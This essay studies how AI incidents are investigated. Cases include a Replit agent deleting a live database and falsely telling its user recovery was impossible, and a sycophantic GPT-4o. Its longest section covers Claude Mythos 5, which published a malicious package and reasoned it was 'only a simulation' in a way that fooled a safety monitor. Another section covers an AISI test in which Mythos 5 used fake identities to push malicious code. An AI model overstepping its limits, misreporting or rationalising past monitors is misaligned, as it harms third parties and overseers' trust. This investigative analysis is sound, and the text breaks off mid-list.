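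From August 5, Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a string of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

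A faulty setting, introduced on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed that change on September 2.

The last bug was in the step that picks a token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. On August 26 Anthropic released new code for this step. Its engineers believed they had fixed the problem behind a workaround from December 2024, so they removed the workaround. But it had also been hiding a fault in the approximate method, which could drop the most probable token.

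Suppose this happened to the refund assistant after "You are", when the model gives "not" a probability of 67%, "eligible" 24% and "welcome" 9%. If the software drops "not", the other two probabilities are scaled up to total 100%, and "eligible" rises to 73%. The assistant would usually start to promise a refund even though the model gave a refusal the higher probability, and nobody could find out why by studying the model's weights.

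The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, though its engineers never reproduced the fault there and that model may not have had it.

Anthropic's regular tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked examples to reproduce the bugs. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes the overall complaint rate. Suppose users complain about 5% of ordinary answers and 15% of answers from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the complaint rate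 rises only to 5.08%. If 16% do, it rises to 6.6%, which is easier to notice. Even so, Anthropic's engineers didn't immediately connect the jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's traffic change.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar search by Anthropic in spring 2026. A change to Claude Code should have deleted Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it did so again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic needed over a week to confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug from its own staff. When it later asked two models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

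In all these cases, engineers could say what would have changed the output. They could also recognise the defect when they found it, as with the receipt program.

### Three lines in Grok's prompt

Instructions to a model are harder to debug, because every line can be reasonable English and still have an effect its author didn't expect. On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI (2025) traced this to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, in which old code added 11 outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. Staff noticed the posts in the morning and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m.

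xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt and checking how Grok's replies changed. It concluded that three lines had led Grok to go along with extremist views already present in a thread. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply "just like a human". xAI deleted the added instructions and reran the threads that had set off the offensive posts to confirm the fix. It published its findings within four days of the incident.

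Like deleting the customer's remark about the bag, this experiment shows what would have changed the output. It doesn't explain why permission to offend people led Grok to praise Hitler rather than just be rude. The instructions could only affect the output through what the underlying language model had learned, although xAI called the fault independent of that model.

The three lines may not be the whole cause either. PolitiFact reports that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also linked the behaviour to a weekend update. xAI did not discuss that change in its statement. Deleting the three lines can show that the posts depended on them, but not that the lines would have produced the posts without the weekend change.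 Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which fits poorly with the idea that Grok was echoing users.

Outside tests support the claim that a few words of instruction can shift Grok's answers. The New York Times asked it political questions at different times, and by July 11 xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them, according to The Decoder. Two months earlier, xAI had also blamed a prompt change when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", even in reply to a question about a baseball player. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes an xAI statement that dates the unauthorised edit to about 3:15 a.m. on May 14.

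xAI gave no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. Anthropic did publish one for a much milder case. On April 16, 2026, it had told Claude Code to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final answers, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had turned up no harm. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance, and they reversed the change on April 20.

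### The flattering GPT-4o

Training can introduce a fault that isn't in any prompt. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's staff could see the problem. They edited the system prompt that night to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday they began to restore the previous model, which took about a day.

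Users got more balanced answers again, which is strong evidence that the update was to blame. But the update combined several changes. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) is more detailed and more cautious. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards responses that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

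Invented numbers show how this could happen:

| Response | Main signal | User ratings | Total at 80% / 20% | Total at 50% / 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Neither signal has changed its opinion of either response, but giving more weight to user ratings makes flattery the winner.

OpenAI also mentioned changes to memory and fresher data, and said that each change "may have played a part". To separate their effects, it would have had to train and compare versions of the model that each lacked one change. It reported no such experiment and called its explanation an "early assessment". The rollback established which update caused the behaviour, but OpenAI's explanation of why remained a plausible guess, which it didn't need to confirm before restoring the old model.

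OpenAI could have caught the update's sycophancy earlier. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

### A reward for goblins

OpenAI had more success tracing ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin", which rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the habit was hard to trace because no test score fell and the habit grew across several models, so there was no obvious release to reverse.

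The first good clue came months later, with GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then took responses that a model had written to the same tasks during training and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to favour the responses containing those words.

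Training had applied this reward only in the Nerdy setting, but the model also mentioned goblins outside that setting. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they had increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. It attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward makes creature words more common, developers reuse some of the model's answers as training examples, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5.

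This investigation comes closer than the others to explaining why a model had a tendency in the first place. The evidence that the reward favoured goblins is good because the comparison held the task fixed. The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker, since OpenAI doesn't report training the same model again without the reward. The habit was also hard to undo. Mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, but GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often even though it never had that setting. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, and in the meantime had to instruct GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning goblins.

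### The agent that said recovery was impossible

In July 2025 an AI agent made by the coding company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a freeze on all changes. When asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries returned nothing. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back, but he was able to recover it.

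The agent's claim about panic is much harder to check than its claim about recovery, which was easily proved false. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

His company, SaaStr, points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have had nothing to base its answer on. This explanation is more useful than panic or lying. SaaStr also notes that the damage was possible because the app used a single database for both development and live data. Replit announced separate databases within days and gave the agent access to the documentation. It now connects the agent's sessions to the development database.

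A separate database would have saved the live data whatever led the agent to run the command, so Replit could deal with the main danger without explaining the agent's behaviour. But that fix could leave the behaviour unchanged. Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, and SaaStr doubts that the new features would enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV (2025).

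### Why changing it back works

In most of the other cases, something had changed at a known time and engineers could reverse it:

| What changed | When | Time until a fix or shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's request routing | August 5, 2025 | 30 days |
| Claude's server settings | August 25, 2025 | 8 days |
| Haiku 3.5's token selection | August 26, 2025 | 9 days |
| Claude Code's stored reasoning | March 26, 2026 | 15 days |
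| Claude Code's length limits | April 16, 2026 | 4 days |
| Grok's instructions | July 7, 2025 | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's training | April 24, 2025 | 4 days |
| The goblin habit | no single date | months |

Much of the delay was in noticing the problem and connecting it to a change. Grok's posts were obviously wrong, whereas a slightly worse answer from Claude looked like chance variation.

Engineers can compare a faulty output with the output of an earlier version of the system, which a record of one run doesn't let them do. If the shop's assistant began promising refunds the day after someone edited its prompt, they can restore the old prompt, replay the customer's message and see whether it still promises a refund. If the assistant has made such promises since its launch, there is no earlier version without the fault, and the engineers have to work out for themselves which changes to test.

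Engineers can also wrongly blame the most recent change. Google describes an app that became almost ten times slower on a Saturday, when nobody was releasing anything. Engineers suspected a type of database request that had become more common at the same time, until they found that pages that didn't use the database were also slow. A security scan had triggered an old bug and filled the app with thousands of useless records. A chatbot's behaviour could likewise shift because its customers start asking different questions. Google adds that a failure may occur only when several factors combine, and that engineers can often identify only probable causes because they can't reproduce the failure at will.

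### What companies choose to publish

Nobody can work out from these reports how often companies find the cause of an incident. A company has more reason to publish an investigation that ended with a fix than one that failed, and it chooses which figures to include. Outsiders usually can't repeat the work because they don't have the old model, the training rewards or the server records. Independent investigators help only partly. After two outside firms and OpenAI published reports in August 2026 on an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) identified matters that OpenAI still had not disclosed.

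A thorough and candid report can also be incomplete. In October 2025 OpenAI assigned a team to investigate complaints that Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small causes rather than a single large one, such as older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions.

In January 2026 an outside developer, Fitch, reported in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that he had traced severe slowdowns to a security change OpenAI released on October 1, a month before OpenAI's own report. The change removed settings that some programs needed to find fast mathematical libraries, so those programs silently used slow ones. In Fitch's test, a calculation that took 0.24 seconds with the settings took 2.7 seconds without them. The problem affected only certain setups, so it can't account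 for all the complaints. OpenAI merged a fix the day after Fitch reported the problem and credited him in the release notes. The cause was a change with a known date that engineers could reverse, but the changed code ran before Codex started logging, so the logs contained no sign of it.

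## The 2026 package-upload incident: a first explanation and its correction

In July 2026 Anthropic found that a test network that should have been sealed was open to the internet. This was easy to recognise as a defect, like the faults in Claude's routing software. It explained how several Claude models had reached other organisations' computers, but not why they had attacked them. Anthropic gave an explanation for the attacks on July 30 and withdrew an important part of it on September 9, after further investigation. That investigation is probably the most thorough any company has published into why a model acted as it did.

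### What Claude Mythos 5 did

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems, partly to design safeguards. In these tests, a model had to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, an exercise called capture the flag. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, it did. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. As is standard for such tests, they ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

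Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a run of 1,881 actions by Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models. The model reached the real internet at about action 30. It had read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain package, and no package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it.

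Mythos 5 then spent most of the run trying to open an account with the registry. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Around action 1,400 it published the package, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that firm's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

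Anthropic found the incident only because it began searching 141,006 of its test runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. By July 24, Anthropic had found this incident and two others, which involved Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model.

### The July explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, said that Mythos 5 had believed the registry was part of the simulation. It described the three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. On this account, the models had done what the exercise required while holding a false but arguably reasonable belief.

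The same post contained evidence that did not fit this account well. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, concluding that the environment was staged because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' security certificates and the system clock gave the year as 2026. The certificates and the date were genuine.

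Anthropic also saw a hopeful pattern, in which newer models behaved better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Opus 4.7, the oldest model, kept attacking a system it recognised as real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest, realised that its target was real and stopped.

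A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) no longer treated the matter as mainly operational. It named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and recklessness, and left open how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have stated the models' beliefs so confidently when its only evidence was what the models had said, and that it had made this error because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It also renamed motivated reasoning "biased reasoning", meaning that the models read evidence selectively, in ways that favoured what they were already doing.

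### Reading the reasoning

Anthropic's researchers first read what Mythos 5 had written before each action. It described the tool outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not raise whether they were real or simulated in 27%. It clearly labeled them as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. The researchers then showed the outputs one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them to be real.

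So the model could recognise the evidence. But the gap between 1% and 79% overstates the bias. The researchers asked the copies the question directly, but nobody had asked the original. The original had also seen a prompt, which the copies hadn't, saying there was no internet access, so it could reasonably have taken the evidence to be simulated.

How long that stays reasonable depends on the evidence. By Bayes' rule,

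odds of "real" after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if real ÷ chance if simulated)

Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each tool output is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. One output raises the probability that the internet is real from 1% to only about 4%, but five raise it to 91%. Mythos 5 saw hundreds of tool outputs.

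This calculation assumes that each output is separate evidence, but a good enough simulation would produce all of them. Mythos 5 settled on the theory that it was in such a simulation. After finding a number of real domains, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Such a theory can explain almost any observation, so the sensible response is to look for a test that the simulation would fail. Mythos 5 never ran systematic tests of this kind after reaching the internet, and Anthropic calls the model's assessment of the situation negligent as well as biased.

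The written reasoning also misled an automated monitor. Anthropic replayed the incident to the monitor, which is based on a language model and looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

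### Asking the model again

The researchers also cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question from a human, and sampled Mythos 5's answers. The method's main weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the answer depends on how the question is worded. Mythos 5 often gave a different account when asked "What's going on?" than when asked "Are you connected to the real internet?"

When asked whether its actions might affect real systems, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to publishing the package. The share stayed near 60% until about action 170 and fell to about 15% by action 250. It was close to zero when the model published the package, more than a thousand actions later.

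A simple mistake at the start does not easily explain that sequence, because the doubts were most common when the model chose its plan. But the share also changed sharply at points unrelated to new evidence. Twice during the run, software compacted the model's context, replacing the long record of earlier steps with a shorter one. The share fell to near zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second. What the model said about the danger therefore depended partly on which parts of its history were still in its context.

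Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when promised privacy. It did so in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with people. Another possibility is that the promise of privacy works as a hint, since people seldom offer confidentiality unless they think there is something to confess. The timing of the question mattered less. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers just after dangerous actions and 17% after others, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

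Pressing the model made its answers less consistent. At action 81, the researchers asked for the probability that its target was real, and Mythos 5 said 5%. When they asked why it was continuing anyway, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. When it had admitted some possibility of harm, this kind of challenge led it to claim certainty in 56% of cases and to stop or scale back in 7%.

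Mythos 5 may have produced each probability afresh to suit the question, without using any settled estimate. Anthropic infers that at least one of the two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs, but that may assume too much. Claude 3.5 Haiku also misdescribed how it had added two numbers, and that error can be explained without supposing that it was hiding anything.

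### Rerunning with different evidence

Reruns don't depend on the model's account of itself. The researchers reran the transcript from action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. At each point, they edited the preceding output to make the internet look more real or more fake, for example by adding genuine or fake certificate details, and sampled the next five turns.

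At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of reruns without the signs of reality and 88% with them. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns either way. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of reruns, whatever the evidence. In one rerun, the model wrote "or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

Macar and colleagues found that models often ignore hand-written edits, but Mythos 5 clearly processed this one, because it wrote about it. Its stated doubt rose eightfold, but its behaviour did not change accordingly. The July explanation, that Mythos 5 acted because it believed the internet was simulated, is therefore at best incomplete.

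The first explanation is still partly right. In another set of reruns, the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not an imitation. Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route in these reruns, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Whether the internet was real did affect what the model did, but only when the evidence ruled out any other interpretation.

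The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how long before the decision it appeared:

| Model turns between the reminder and the decision | Reruns that stopped |
|---|---|
| no reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. Part of the effect may simply reflect language models' tendency to continue patterns in their context. If the turns after the reminder came from the original run, the model was continuing a record in which it had apparently read the instruction and carried on anyway.

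These reruns have limits. Another Claude model simulated the tool outputs in the longer reruns, and language models did most of the grading. Each rerun also began with a transcript that already contained questionable behaviour, so some of the behaviour that followed may have been imitation. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison.

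### Readings of the activations

The last method was to look for a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and what its activations contained, using two tools. The NLA turns an activation into a paragraph of English. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word.

The lens picked up words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Mythos 5 explicitly described the environment as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the NLA's text contained a sign that the environment was real. In one of those 44, the model's reasoning mentioned a simulated payment page while the NLA's text described a real one.

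Anthropic treats these readings as inconclusive by themselves and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt, which seems right. The payment page was real, so the activation may have recorded only that a genuine-looking page had loaded, without any judgement that the exercise was affecting the real world. NLA outputs also contain many false statements. The 19% figure needs to be compared with the result from a test that truly was simulated. If an NLA gave signs of "real" for 19% of actions there too, the figure would not be evidence of hidden doubt.

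The NLA also described some of the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisation, with phrases like "building a justification for continuing". A stable sign of this appeared in 103 of 2,430 answers, about 4%. Anthropic points out that this may be harmless, because the model was arguing in those answers that its situation was simulated, and the NLA may just have summarised the text.

Anthropic says it most trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a fair reason to be cautious about newer tools, but the July account was wrong because it relied on written reasoning. The reruns did the most to expose the error, because they tested whether the stated belief affected the action.

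### The model that stopped

The research model is the one that had looked best in July. Its target was available for only 24 hours, but the exercise ran longer. When the target shut down, the model searched for it on the internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it used about 50,000 tokens to investigate whether that internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica, treated neighbouring machines as other competitors' targets, and attacked several, gaining access to one. At action 1,238 it identified the name of a real company, labelled it out of scope and stopped.

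When the researchers reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the decision Anthropic had praised was rare. The decision did depend on the evidence, because the rate fell to zero when they replaced the company's name with an invented one. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's reasoning themselves. The model backed off in 0% of reruns when this opening called the internet simulated, 14% when it was neutral, and 100% when it called the internet real.

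Even at a rate of 5.5%, the model might eventually have stopped. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if the same considerations would have led it to the same decision every time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, the transcript shows one draw from a distribution, like the shop's single refund, but the July post presented it as a sign of the model's character.

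This model also read the evidence one-sidedly. During its investigation, it labelled 31% of its findings as signs of a real system, while separate copies that were shown the same items one by one labelled 66% that way. When the researchers replayed the investigation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, but it reported at least some bias every time they asked. In every rerun where it had a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command within four turns of losing its target.

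That last experiment suggests a partial cause outside the model. The exercise had become impossible and offered no way out, so the model kept looking for something to attack. In a fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

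### Real, but part of the exercise

Opus 4.7's behaviour needed yet another explanation. Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company, and after failing to break into the fictional one, it found the real company's website. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. In its reasoning, it called the site real. When asked follow-up questions, it said the site was real 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said that it had permission. It favoured the theory that the organisers had arranged for the real company to take part.

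The researchers tested both ideas by adding different kinds of evidence:

| What they added | Reruns that accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| nothing | 69% |
| a registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| a notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real had almost no effect, as one would expect of a model that already thought so, while evidence about permission had a large one. An edited rerun should separate two candidate causes in this way. The result also makes it harder to describe the incidents as one failure with one cause. Opus 4.7 raised the question of permission unprompted in just 1.5% of reruns, but when the researchers asked who exactly had authorised the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had.

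### Looking for a cause in training

All these experiments concern what Mythos 5 did with a given context, not why it had such tendencies or why it seems to have had them more strongly than other models. In a simulated version of the exercise, where the only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they can be compared because all the models faced the same auditor.

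Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training data and did not find a definitive root cause. It first checked whether training had rewarded the habit, which should have made it more common as training went on. During Mythos 5's training, a classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of episodes early on and 2.0% late. Most of these had little to do with simulations. The largest group, 42%, was arguments that the grader wouldn't check some rule.

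A closer match turned up in a small set of tasks where models operate websites and applications. Design mistakes made some of these tasks unsolvable. Mythos 5 sometimes responded by guessing passwords or making up financial details, reasoning that the site was only a mock-up. In one case it paid with a colleague's card because "it's a sandbox anyway". The rate of such behaviour fell from 0.65% to 0.14% during training, so training did not obviously encourage it either.

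In those tasks, the model was right that the site was fake. Anthropic suggests that models may learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, since so much of their training takes place in one. This is plausible, and would explain why Mythos 5 found an elaborate replica of the internet easier to accept than a person would. It doesn't explain why Mythos 5 differed from other models, which also train largely in simulations.

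The best lead was a set of training exercises that Anthropic had left out of the released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which included a few early exercises designed to teach restraint, such as an impossible task that rewards the model only for accepting failure. Staff worried that these exercises made the model lazy, found the version without them much more usable, and released that one. Later, the researchers resumed training from a mid-training checkpoint with a broader set of such exercises. They scored the models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version trained with the broader set about 2.8.

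Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. The comparison is good evidence that the exercises reduce biased reasoning, because both versions started from the same checkpoint. It doesn't show where the bias came from, any more than a drug that lowers a fever shows what caused the fever. No one reran the original incident with the improved version, either. Several older Claude models had also scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale but, as far as Anthropic knows, had done nothing as serious.

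Anthropic also suspects that flawed training tasks teach models to cheat, and that cheating leads to a general willingness to cross boundaries. To test this, it trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that a model could cheat at. In a scenario based on the OpenAI incident, that version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models did. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic had found flaws in more than 10% of its own training tasks during a review in the spring. But the experiment shows only that cheating can produce such behaviour, and the released Mythos 5, whose conduct needed explaining, scored zero on this test.

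In July, engineers found that the test environments were not sealed, which is a good candidate for the incident's root cause. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if they had been sealed. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, accordingly gives misconfigured test environments as the cause. As with Replit's shared database, fixing the environment removes the immediate danger but does not change the model's tendencies.

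### Error, bias or indifference

Mythos 5 may have made a sincere mistake, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion, or not cared whether its victims were real. The reruns are evidence against the extreme versions of each explanation.

If the model had merely been mistaken, it should have become less likely to attack as the evidence against its belief grew. Mythos 5 became less likely to attack only when the evidence was beyond dispute. Sincere belief would also be a poor excuse for what it did at action 81. A person who fires a gun at a stranger, thinking there is a 5% chance that it is loaded, is reckless even if the 5% is an honest estimate. Anthropic's charge of recklessness is therefore easier to defend than its charge of bias, because it holds on almost any view of what the model believed, provided that the model represented some real chance of harm.

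Complete indifference is hard to reconcile with the reruns in which a single plain statement ended the original attack. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 remarked that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, but it wasn't weighing a harmful action in any of them. The results at action 67 do fit indifference to a moderate risk well.

Biased reasoning fits the most evidence, including the doubts that faded once the model had a plan and the reminder that stopped working within three turns. But the phrase suggests a motive, a wish to finish the task that distorts the model's judgement, and the same results could arise without one. By the middle of the run, the context contained many of Mythos 5's own statements that the internet was simulated, and the model may have kept repeating them because they were there. The copies that judged 79% of the outputs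 to be real lacked the prompt, the task and the model's earlier claims all at once. Deleting only the earlier claims and rerunning the model would help show how much of the bias came from self-repetition and how much from the task.

The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning to be misleading, and no sign in any of the four incidents that a model tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic reports that its staff sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight its account of its reasoning deserves. That disagreement may not matter much when choosing whether training should target bias or recklessness. But it matters a lot to what the July post tried to establish, which is what the model believed when it published the package, and the evidence does not settle that question.

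### What outsiders have been able to check

Anthropic chose the experiments, ran them on its own models and wrote up the results. Its correction made the company look worse than the first version had, which is some reason to trust it. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript. Even without a transcript, outsiders could confirm parts of what happened. Hakan (2026) describes in *Edition 14* how someone with no inside access correctly identified the uploaded package, apparently weeks before the September assessment. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the reruns or the activation readings without access to the model.

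METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed, which included the January incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

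The Decoder reported that METR had called in July for investigations into what "motives" drive an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produce them. The agreement with Anthropic ran for an initial eight weeks and allowed for extensions. As of late November 2026, METR's list of publications included no report on the incidents. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers part of the company's August risk report and is based on that document alone. A second team has examined Mythos 5's conduct alongside Anthropic in only one published case, a separate British test covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

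## The AISI incident: two teams examine the same transcripts

The British test belonged to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous capabilities. AISI and Anthropic studied the same transcripts with different experiments and published on the same day. They found similar behaviour in Mythos 5. They disagree about why newer models, which are better at recognising tests, also behave better.

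### One hour, one week, three months

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models in 122 runs of capture-the-flag exercises in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its staff deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents not to use the open internet to reach their goal. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

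Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28. Within an hour, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. On August 4, AISI published an account that already named some contributing factors, including a mistake in some prompts that prohibited the intended solution. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with the faulty prompt, the model tried the forbidden route anyway.

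In August, AISI could not yet tell to what extent the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". On October 23, 87 days after the alert, AISI published its study of why Mythos 5 attacked.

### Editing the model's notes

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this was why it attacked them. Their method makes use of the summaries that software writes when it compacts a model's context. They worked in four steps:

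1. They stopped the transcript when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and had the software produce a summary.
2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications. Among other things, these stated that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainers were not authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people.
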